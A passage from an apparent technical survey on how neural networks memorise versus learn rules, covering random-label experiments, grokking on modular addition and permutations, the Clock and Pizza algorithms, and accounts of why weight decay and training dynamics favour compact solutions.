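Random labels follow no rule, like the buttons set by coin tosses in the corridor, so a network can fit them only by memorising. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent, the usual training method, can build a table-like solution when nothing shorter exists. Their random-label runs cannot show that it does so when a rule is available.

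### How the same networks fit real data

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) compared how networks fit real and random data. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. All the examples should be equally hard for a method that stores them one by one. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When noise replaced the images, the error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. With real images and random labels, they varied somewhat more than chance, which suggests that the network was using patterns shared between the images.

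They also trained networks on data in which between 20% and 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on held-out real data peaked before the networks had fitted their training sets, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had learned the general pattern first and memorised the exceptions later.

Arpit and colleagues qualified the earlier result by testing each regulariser at different strengths. They looked for settings that made random labels harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real images. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with training on images slightly altered to cause mistakes. A well-tuned regulariser can therefore slow memorisation considerably, even though the usual settings rarely stop it.

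Liu and Lu (2026) revised the earlier claim that networks learn patterns before they memorise. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, they trained small networks on addition modulo 113 with some wrong answers in the training data. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones. Liu and Lu argue that a wrong label can produce a larger correction than a right one when each update uses the whole training set, as theirs did, rather than the small batches that Arpit and colleagues used.

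One study tracked accuracy on held-out data, while the other compared two parts of the training data. Networks also tend to memorise correct sums before they find the rule, so there may have been no pattern for them to learn first. But Liu and Lu saw the same order with handwritten digits, where patterns are easy to find. Networks therefore often learn patterns first, but not always.

### What early layers learn from random labels

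Random labels carry no information about what an image shows, but the images still have structure. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images with true ones. It learned the second set faster than a network that started from scratch, even when they first scaled its weights back to their original overall size.

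Maennel and colleagues start their explanation with the first layer, where each filter processes a small patch of the image. They prove, for an idealised distribution of inputs, that training on random labels aligns the first-layer weights on average with the principal components of the patches. These components are the independent ways in which patches vary most, such as in overall brightness. The random starting weights and random labels favour no direction, so any preferred direction must come from the images.

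To check this, they drew new filters at random with the same statistics as the trained ones. In a simple network, these filters produced almost all of the speed-up. They then computed starting weights for three layers directly from unlabelled images, which raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%.

In other settings, training on random labels slowed later learning. Many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding to new images. Making the network wider reduced the problem.

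Even a network that memorises its labels can learn something general about its inputs, though not a rule for the answers. A lookup table also has to recognise an input before it can retrieve the entry, and the network's early layers may do something similar by describing images in a way that helps later layers tell them apart.

### Do memorising networks work like lookup tables?

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels for CIFAR10. The networks agreed on the training images, but on unseen images they gave confident answers that differed from one network to another. Networks trained on true labels agreed much more often.

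Twenty copies of a lookup table with the same default would agree on every unseen image, as would 20 nearest-neighbour methods with the same measure of similarity. The memorising networks work like neither, because their answers to new images depend on their random starting weights. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had similarly concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

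Attri and Guth also counted how many times training had to show each example before a network fitted 95% of the set. If a network stored each example independently, this number should not depend on how many others there were. Instead it fell as the set grew, following

t(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of examples. For random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000. The formula gives 59 showings per example for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. Attri and Guth conclude that the examples are not memorised independently, but they do not identify the mechanism.

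A simpler explanation may be that each example needed about 35 showings and training needed a further 75,000 to get started, whatever the size of the dataset. The total would then be an + b showings, which is the formula multiplied by n. The value of b was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, which fits this explanation. The result also conflicts with the finding by Arpit and colleagues that larger sets of noisy data took more passes to memorise. The two studies used different networks, and storing one example may interfere with storing others when a network has little spare capacity.

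Memorising random labels also produces weights that take more numbers to describe. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the random-label test on three types of network and finds that the inner layers have low rank when trained on true labels and much higher rank when trained on random ones. The rank of a grid of weights is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. A 512 by 512 grid has 262,144 entries, but if its rank is 10, about 10,000 numbers are enough to describe it.

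A layered network built entirely from small lookup tables can generalise. Satrajit Chatterjee built one in 2018, in which each table read a few bits from the layer below and stored the most common training answer for each pattern of bits. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), the network generalised on a simplified task with handwritten digits but is unlikely to work on harder ones. Although every part is a table, the network as a whole fails the row test because many images share each entry.

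### Where the memorised examples are

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found evidence against the belief, common among researchers for some years, that networks memorise in their last few layers. They took image networks trained with 10% wrong labels, reset one layer at a time, and retrained that layer using only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave the memorised wrong answer to nearly all of the mislabelled images, so those layers weren't where the wrong labels were stored.

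They then looked for the smallest number of neurons (a network's individual units) they had to remove to change a given answer. Changing the answer for a mislabelled image took about a third as many removals as for a correctly labelled one, often around five. The neurons removed for mislabelled images were scattered across layers.

Maini and colleagues also trained networks to keep the two kinds of storage in separate neurons. Some neurons were always active during training, while others were active only when particular examples appeared. Switching off the second group after training cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR10 images from 99% to 3%, but had little effect on accuracy for the other images. This design comes close to giving each example its own row in a lookup table. Ordinary training doesn't separate neurons this way, and if an answer depends on five neurons, those neurons may also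 contribute to other answers.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about which parts of a network memorise. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt to confine repeated text to chosen neurons in a language model. Removing those neurons increasingly harmed performance on other text as training went on. *Reason to Rote* (2025) suggests that this may be because memorisation builds on the general computation. In language models trained on reasoning problems with some wrong answers, the parts that produce correct answers appear to be a subset of those that produce memorised ones.

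Memorisation may be easier to find in directions, which are combinations of many weights, than in individual neurons. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) trained an image network with 86 million parameters on ImageNet with 10% random labels. They ranked directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the average error rises when the weights move that way. Moving the weights along a direction used for many images clearly affects the average, while moving them along one used for a single memorised image has very little effect. In the last layer, the 10% of directions with the highest curvature responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorised ones. Stronger weight decay usually made the separation sharper.

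### A rule hidden under wrong answers

Liu and Lu trained networks on half of the 12,769 sums in addition modulo 113, after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. At 80%, about 1,280 correct sums remained, against about 5,110 wrong ones. A large enough network fitted the wrong answers and did poorly on unseen sums, much as a lookup table would.

The rule was nevertheless present in the weights. Each hidden neuron has one weight for every number from 0 to 112, and these weights tend to rise and fall in a regular wave. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron. The filtered network answered almost all unseen sums correctly, while the discarded part could still reproduce many of the wrong training answers.

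The rule seems to come from training rather than from the filter, because the filter leaves the position of each wave unchanged, and these positions satisfied the relation that a known exact solution for modular addition requires. Keeping or removing whole neurons worked much less well than the filter, which suggests that the rule and the memorised answers share neurons.

Poor accuracy on unseen cases therefore does not prove that a network is only a lookup table. In these experiments, the networks learned the rule by gradient descent even though four-fifths of the training answers contradicted it. Weight decay and 200,000 passes through the data helped, and the researchers could uncover the rule only because they already knew its form.

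## Grokking: from memorised answers to an algorithm

A network trained only on correct answers can memorise them first and learn the rule behind them much later. Power and colleagues discovered this delay, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside a network during that time.

### A long delay

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation on two symbols, then tested them on the rest. Most of the operations were arithmetic modulo 97, including addition, division and polynomials such as x² + xy + y². Others combined permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so the full table has 14,400 cells. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols.

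In the best-known run, a network was trained without weight decay on half of the 9,312 cells in the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training cases right in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. It showed almost no sign of generalising until 100,000 steps, and its test accuracy approached 100% only after about a million. Anyone who tested it at 50,000 steps would have concluded that it had only memorised its training cases.

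The delay depends on how much of the table is in the training data. For permutations, when that share was around 25–30%, reducing it by one percentage point raised the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the median time five to eight times longer. The networks still reached 100% test accuracy, and the time they took to fit the training cases hardly changed. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose together.

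Training did not always find the short rule behind a table. For x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised the training cases as if the answers were random, and never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

In another test, Power and colleagues replaced some training answers with wrong ones. Up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on generalisation, even though the networks fitted them all. So the networks must have combined a rule with stored exceptions.

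### The network that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. It takes three tokens as input, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and first turns each into a list of 128 numbers called an embedding. Four attention heads, each a separate copy of the self-attention step, then combine information about *a* and *b*. A layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and the output weights convert it into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the number with the highest logit.

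These dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, which is ample room to store every sum.

The model was trained with weight decay on 30% of the sums. Each step used all of these training sums, so each step was also an epoch, a full pass through the training data. The model soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

### How the learned algorithm adds

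The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed around a circle, each at a fixed angle from the one before. The angle is w = k × 360°/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle once. With k = 14, each number is 44.6° past the last, and the numbers go round 14 times before returning to the start.

Adding two numbers now means adding their angles. Since 113 steps make exactly k full turns, subtracting 113 doesn't move the point, so the algorithm needs no separate step for the modulus. It works as follows:

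1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(w*a*) and sin(w*a*), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these using the angle-addition identities:
   cos(w(*a* + *b*)) = cos(w*a*) cos(w*b*) − sin(w*a*) sin(w*b*)
   sin(w(*a* + *b*)) = sin(w*a*) cos(w*b*) + cos(w*a*) sin(w*b*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights calculate
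   cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(w(*a* + *b*)) cos(w*c*) + sin(w(*a* + *b*)) sin(w*c*)
   This equals 1, the highest possible value, when *c* is the correct answer.
4. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds the results to get the logit for *c*.

Take 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113, at frequency 14. After removing full turns, 100 lies at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The identities give

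cos(w(*a* + *b*)) = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864

sin(w(*a* + *b*)) = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

This is the point at 210.3°, which is where 37 lies. The score for 37 is therefore (−0.864)² + (−0.504)² = 1.

One frequency is not enough in practice. Eight steps of 44.6° come to 356.8°, almost a full turn, so 45 lies close to 37 and scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores for four possible answers if all five frequencies count equally.

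| Possible answer | Frequency 14 | Frequencies 14 and 35 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | 0.35 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 rules out 45 by placing it almost opposite the correct answer, 37, but 53 scores nearly as high as 37 until the other frequencies are added. With all five frequencies, no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

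The network's embedding is still a table, with a separate row of learned values for each of the 113 numbers. The network cannot work out the row for a number that was absent from training. But each row is used in many sums. To add 100 and 50, the network looks up their rows separately and computes the answer from them, so it fails the row test for the 12,769 sums.

### Evidence that the network works this way

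The first evidence came from the Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves and measures how strong each one is. A list of 113 numbers can contain waves at 56 frequencies. In the embedding, only six were noticeably strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. Most of the neurons also specialised in one frequency each. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in their activity.

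The algorithm also predicts the outputs closely. A weighted total of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the roughly 1.4 million logits (113 × 113 × 113) across all the sums.

Patterns like these could be present without affecting the answers, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so lower is better. Giving every possible answer equal probability results in a loss of 4.73.

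- Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.
- The algorithm predicts that the output weights read only ten combinations of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

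This is much stronger evidence than the waves alone, because it shows that the network's performance depends on the parts the algorithm uses and improves when the rest are removed. Four more networks with different starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, so which ones a network uses depends on chance.

### The algorithm forms before test accuracy jumps

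Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how far the algorithm had developed. They defined two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the algorithm begins to work.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are missing. A memorised set of answers should be spread over all frequencies, so losing five should hardly matter. If the network relies on the algorithm, losing them should ruin its answers.

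These measures divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first phase, the network fits the training sums without using the key frequencies. In the second, the circuit (the part of the network that carries out the algorithm) gradually takes over. The network's answers to the training sums stay correct, but the rising excluded loss shows that it relies increasingly on the key frequencies to produce them. In the third, the network loses its memorised answers, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to weight decay.

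Test accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, after the circuit has formed. Until then, the memorised part interferes with the algorithm on unseen sums. When the researchers removed all but the key frequencies before the memorised part had gone, the network's accuracy improved. The jump therefore results from a gradual change that began earlier inside the network.

Late in circuit formation, the network's outputs still resembled those of a partial lookup table, but the two measures show that its weights already contained a working algorithm.

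However, the two measures depend on knowing the finished algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come. If nobody has worked out the algorithm for a task, a network partway through learning it would still look as if it had only memorised.

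### When there is no delay

Networks can also learn the algorithm without grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the table for addition modulo 113. With 30–50% of the sums, the networks grokked. With 60% or more, they generalised almost at once, and with 10% or 20% they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Every network that generalised, with or without a delay, used the same kind of algorithm.

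The number of training examples alone does not predict whether a network will memorise the answers or learn the rule. The main network learned the rule for addition modulo 113 from about 3,800 sums. For addition modulo 401, networks trained on about 16,000 sums, or 10% of the table, only memorised them, while networks trained on 20% generalised immediately.

Unlimited data also removes the delay. When a network learned to add five-digit numbers from new pairs at every step, almost no pair appeared twice. Memorising old sums would not have helped with new ones, so its training and test losses fell together. The same task produced grokking when the training set was only 700 fixed examples. Networks therefore seem to behave like lookup tables for a long time when they have enough data to learn the rule, but little enough that memorising is easier at first.

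Grokking is also weaker outside such exact tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only with an unusual training setup.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that transformers trained on addition modulo 59 can add perfectly using different algorithms. Some used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock, while others used one it calls the Pizza.

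The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between *a* and *b*. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 o'clock through the centre to 9 o'clock. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

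This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8. More generally, the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the numbers get further apart on the circle, and the algorithm's score for an answer *c* shrinks with it:

Clock: cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

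Pizza: |cos(w(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. In one network, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time and compared the logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%. With only its main circle, this network got 33% of all sums right. It reached 100% by combining several circles that spaced the numbers differently, so that pairs far apart on one circle were closer together on another.

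Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. The Clock has to multiply values from *a* by values from *b*, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Networks with fixed attention learned the Pizza. As Zhong and colleagues gave attention a larger role, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before the switch. Some networks may have combined the two.

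Many of the networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how these networks add. Networks of this kind still reached perfect accuracy on sums they had not seen, so they could not have been lookup tables of their training data.

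More recent work disagrees about how fundamental the differences are. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) mentions a claim by McCracken and colleagues that simple networks and transformers all use the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder method. This method identifies a number from its remainders. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the algorithm in two-layer networks as a majority vote between frequencies. According to this paper, frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and the random starting weights largely determine which one wins.

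### Disputed explanations for permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about what a single kind of network does. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks that combine permutations of five objects. A matrix, or grid of numbers, can represent each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. They concluded that the networks look up a matrix for each input, multiply the two, and compare the result with a matrix for each possible answer. Rotations can also be written as matrices, so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case of this one.

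They had good evidence. Two patterns predicted by the algorithm explained 85% of the variation in their main network's logits, and using only those two lowered the test loss by 70%.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. It found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in one very simple case. According to the paper, many neurons each help determine whether the combined permutation puts a particular object in a particular position, such as object 1 in position 5. There are 25 such pairs of object and position, and the answers together identify the permutation. Other neurons use different ways of dividing the permutations into sets of equal size, called cosets.

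Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits their coset account equally well, because counting the cosets that two permutations share produces the same pattern in the logits. They also tested a prediction that does not follow from the matrix account. The networks' neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, which discards information that the coset method could use. When they changed the neurons to output the absolute value of their input, the loss fell and accuracy stayed at 100%.

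In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed and proposed an explanation that partly unifies their explanations. They also introduced a stricter test, in which a correct explanation should let a program prove that a network is accurate faster than by trying every input. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

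More than half of the networks therefore still lacked a guarantee that strong, even though the task has only 14,400 possible inputs. The dispute is not evidence that the networks were lookup tables, since all three teams were explaining networks that had learned to generalise. But it shows that removing parts of a network and measuring its performance can support an explanation that other researchers later reject. Identifying the mechanism a network uses is much harder than showing that it has done more than memorise.

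### Later findings on other tasks

Multiplication seemed at first to need a messier method than addition, because earlier studies had found waves at every frequency in networks that multiply modulo a prime number. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and they found that the network was multiplying by adding exponents on a circle. A network can therefore look disorganised, as if it had memorised its answers, because of how researchers arrange the data they analyse.

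*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, also grok modular addition and show a similar periodic structure.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further than Nanda and colleagues and argues that the right algorithm is already present when a network first fits its training data. The researchers used simple networks without attention and trained some of them on many wrong answers. They then measured the position of the main wave in each neuron and built an idealised network with clean waves in the same positions. One set of networks got only 0.40% of sums right, but the idealised versions got 95.8% right. The researchers had to know the form of the algorithm, as in Liu and Lu's experiments with wrong answers, but the wave positions came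 from training.

How much a grokked network has learned is also debated. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in Nanda and colleagues' network as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The network found a principle that covers all 12,769 sums, but can apply it only to those 113 symbols and that one modulus.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studies transformers that use the same weights in several layers, and finds that what they learn through grokking transfers poorly to new facts. In some cases, test accuracy jumped even though the expected circuit had not formed. The study did not search widely for such cases, and its results may not apply to other designs. But if the results hold up, a late jump in accuracy is not enough to show that a network has learned the general mechanism.

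## Why weight decay can favour the compact solution

Nanda and colleagues attributed the cleanup phase, in which their network lost its memorised answers, to weight decay, which penalises the network in proportion to the sum of its squared weights. Every weight therefore shrinks slightly at each training step unless fitting the data pushes it back. It isn't obvious why this should favour a rule over a table, because a network that has memorised its training sums already gets them all right, and the penalty doesn't depend on unseen sums.

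### The same confidence from smaller weights

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between two circuits that both fit the training data, one holding memorised answers and one carrying out the algorithm. Once a network gets every training sum right, it can still lower its loss by raising its logits, because this makes it more confident. Higher logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so training settles where the two pressures balance.

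A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the algorithm is more efficient than memorisation, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the algorithm and weakening memorisation, even though no training answer changes. The delay arises because the algorithm develops more slowly than memorisation.

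To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with no neural network. It used two fixed lists of answers, one right for all inputs and the other right only for the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each list counted. At full strength, the correct list had a norm of 1 and the other a norm of 2, but the correct list started with a disadvantage that made it grow slowly. The simulation reproduced the late fall in test loss. When the correct list had a norm of 4 instead, test loss never fell, and when both lists could grow equally fast, test loss fell without a delay.

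In this simulation, a list at strength w adds w^(5/3) times its squared norm to the penalty. For a total strength of 1, the penalty is 4 with only the memorised list and 1 with only the correct list. The penalty is lowest, at 0.92, with a mixture of 8 parts correct to 1 part memorised. More generally, suppose that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the logits by c^κ, where κ was 1.2 in the simulation. Varma and colleagues prove that the best solution is a mixture if κ is below 2, and that it uses only the most efficient circuit if κ is 2 or more.

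Both lists in the simulation are lookup tables, so the simulation can't be used to explain why a rule would incur a smaller weight-decay penalty. That explanation depends on the size of the training set.

### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store each new training sum, but the algorithm already gives the right answer to it. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the algorithm's efficiency stays the same.

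A toy calculation shows what follows. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and Varma and colleagues give no formula of this kind. Suppose the memorising circuit uses separate weights for each sum, and that reaching a given logit adds c to the squared norm for every sum. Memorising D sums then costs cD. The algorithm costs a fixed amount G. The two costs are equal when

D_crit = G/c

With c = 1 and G = 1,000, the critical dataset size is 1,000 sums. The weight-decay penalty for memorising the 3,830 sums in Nanda and colleagues' training set would be 3.83 times the penalty for the algorithm, and for 500 sums it would be half. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalties for memorising and for the algorithm by the same factor, so it doesn't change the critical size.

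Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm that each solution needed in networks trained on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorise, and others on many correct sums, so that they used the algorithm almost exclusively. To produce a given logit, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the networks using the algorithm did not. The norm needed varied considerably with the starting weights in both groups, and the most efficient memorisers needed less than some networks that had learned the algorithm.

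### Reverting to memorisation

The account predicts that a network that has learned the algorithm should lose it if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training them on only a small subset, which they already answered correctly. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, an effect they call "ungrokking".

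The final accuracy changed sharply with the size of the subset, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the cancellation in the toy calculation suggests. Many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks gave similar results. This is the best evidence for the account, because a network that had a working algorithm replaced it with stored answers when those needed smaller weights.

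Near the critical size, neither circuit should have a clear advantage, so the network might keep a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each. At least six generalised only partially by the end of training, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before improving. One network trained on 1,532 sums stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then reached 100%, perhaps because a more efficient version of the algorithm had developed.

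These runs also show that the critical size depends on where training starts, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached roughly 70% accuracy, but networks that had already generalised could keep that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 sums. Varma and colleagues accept that their concept of a critical size is oversimplified.

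### Starting weights that are too large

*Omnigrok* traces the delay before generalisation to the size of the starting weights. It reports experiments that trained networks with the weight norm fixed at various values. With small training sets, training loss was low at every norm above a certain level, but test loss was lowest in a limited range and rose beyond it. A network that starts above this range quickly finds a nearby solution that fits only the training data. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the norm falls into the range where the network generalises.

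If weight decay of strength γ is the only influence on the norm, a starting norm w₀ shrinks as w₀e^(−γt). It reaches the target norm w_c after

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. The researchers confirmed this in a small network that learned to imitate another, starting with weights twice the usual size. With starting weights half the usual size, the network generalised quickly even without weight decay. They also produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 training images. On an arithmetic task, they nearly removed grokking by holding the norm at a small value. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), changing only the scale of the starting weights moved networks smoothly between grokking and ordinary learning on modular addition.

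Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, point out a gap in this explanation. In many standard networks, multiplying all weights by the same positive number scales the outputs but doesn't change which answer scores highest, so the network can give the same answers at any positive norm. A small norm therefore can't by itself make such a network generalise, and the explanation must lie in how training reaches its solution.

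### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking occurs when a network first fits its data through "lazy" training and only later learns useful features through "rich" training. In lazy training, the outputs change almost in proportion to changes in the weights, and the internal features stay as the random starting weights made them, so the network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed measure of similarity. In rich training, the features adapt to the task.

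Kumar and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 23, using a network with one hidden layer, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose, so grokking does not require the norm to shrink. They could also lengthen or remove the delay before it generalised by multiplying the network's output by a constant, which changes how lazy training is. The same method worked on handwritten digits and with a transformer like Nanda and colleagues'. They conclude that large starting weights matter because they make training lazy.

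Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove why lazy training, in which a network behaves like a kernel method, does badly on modular addition. Like the nearest-neighbour method, a kernel method that treats all symbols alike can't tell which numbers are close together, so it needs training on a fixed share of all possible sums, however large the modulus. They also prove that a two-layer network can succeed with a shrinking share if it separates right answers from wrong ones clearly while keeping its largest weight small. If we ignore logarithmic factors, the share it needs halves when the modulus becomes eight times larger.

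Lyu and colleagues prove that the switch can be sudden in networks with a large starting scale A and weak weight decay λ. At first the weights shrink together, to a size of about Ae^(−λt) at time t, and hardly change direction. While they are large, tiny changes of direction are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy. At about t = (ln A)/λ, such tiny changes are no longer enough. Soon afterwards, the network approaches a solution that meets the mathematical conditions for fitting the data with the smallest norm.

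In one example from Lyu and colleagues, a simple network learns a 97 by 97 multiplication table, with its entries scaled down, from 5% of the cells. They prove that, with very large starting weights, the lazy network reproduces the cells it has seen, copies each to its mirror image across the diagonal, and fills the rest with zeros, which makes it a lookup table with a default answer. They also prove that, with enough cells, training eventually recovers the whole table almost exactly. In their experiment, the network fitted the cells it had seen in about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million.

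### Rounding errors in the softmax

A network usually turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^z for each logit z by the sum of e^z over all possible answers. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) argues that rounding errors in this sum explain why grokking often fails without weight decay.

In the standard 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than 2^(−23) to 1 leaves 1. If the correct logit is more than about 16 above each of the others, their contributions to the sum disappear. The computed loss for that example is then exactly zero, and it no longer pushes the correct logit up. Prieto and colleagues found that networks reach this point because, once they have fitted the training data, most of each update scales up the weights, which raises the network's confidence without changing its answers.

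They tested two remedies on tasks where networks without weight decay normally only memorise:

- StableMax replaces e^z with a function that grows much more slowly. The function is z + 1 when z is zero or positive, and 1/(1 − z) when z is negative. Networks trained with it on 40% of the sums modulo 113 grokked without weight decay, and their weight norms increased substantially.
- ⊥Grad removes the part of each update that scales the weights up or down. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without the usual delay.

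On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the scaling, which lets learning continue. The results are strong evidence that rounding errors can stop generalisation, but they explain less well why continued learning should lead to a rule instead of another way of storing the training answers.

Prieto and colleagues also gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own separate input. This made the training sums harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. The delay therefore depends on how the inputs represent the numbers as well as on the arithmetic.

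### What happens without weight decay

Power and colleagues' network for division modulo 97 had already grokked without weight decay. Later experiments vary in what else they changed:

| Study | Task | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| *Omnigrok* | A property of molecules, with starting weights three times the usual size | Sharp, late fall in test loss |
| Kumar and colleagues | Addition modulo 23 | Grokking with a rising weight norm |
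| Lyu and colleagues | Addition modulo 97 | Eventual generalisation, but no sudden jump |
| Prieto and colleagues | Addition modulo 113, with StableMax | Grokking with a rising weight norm |

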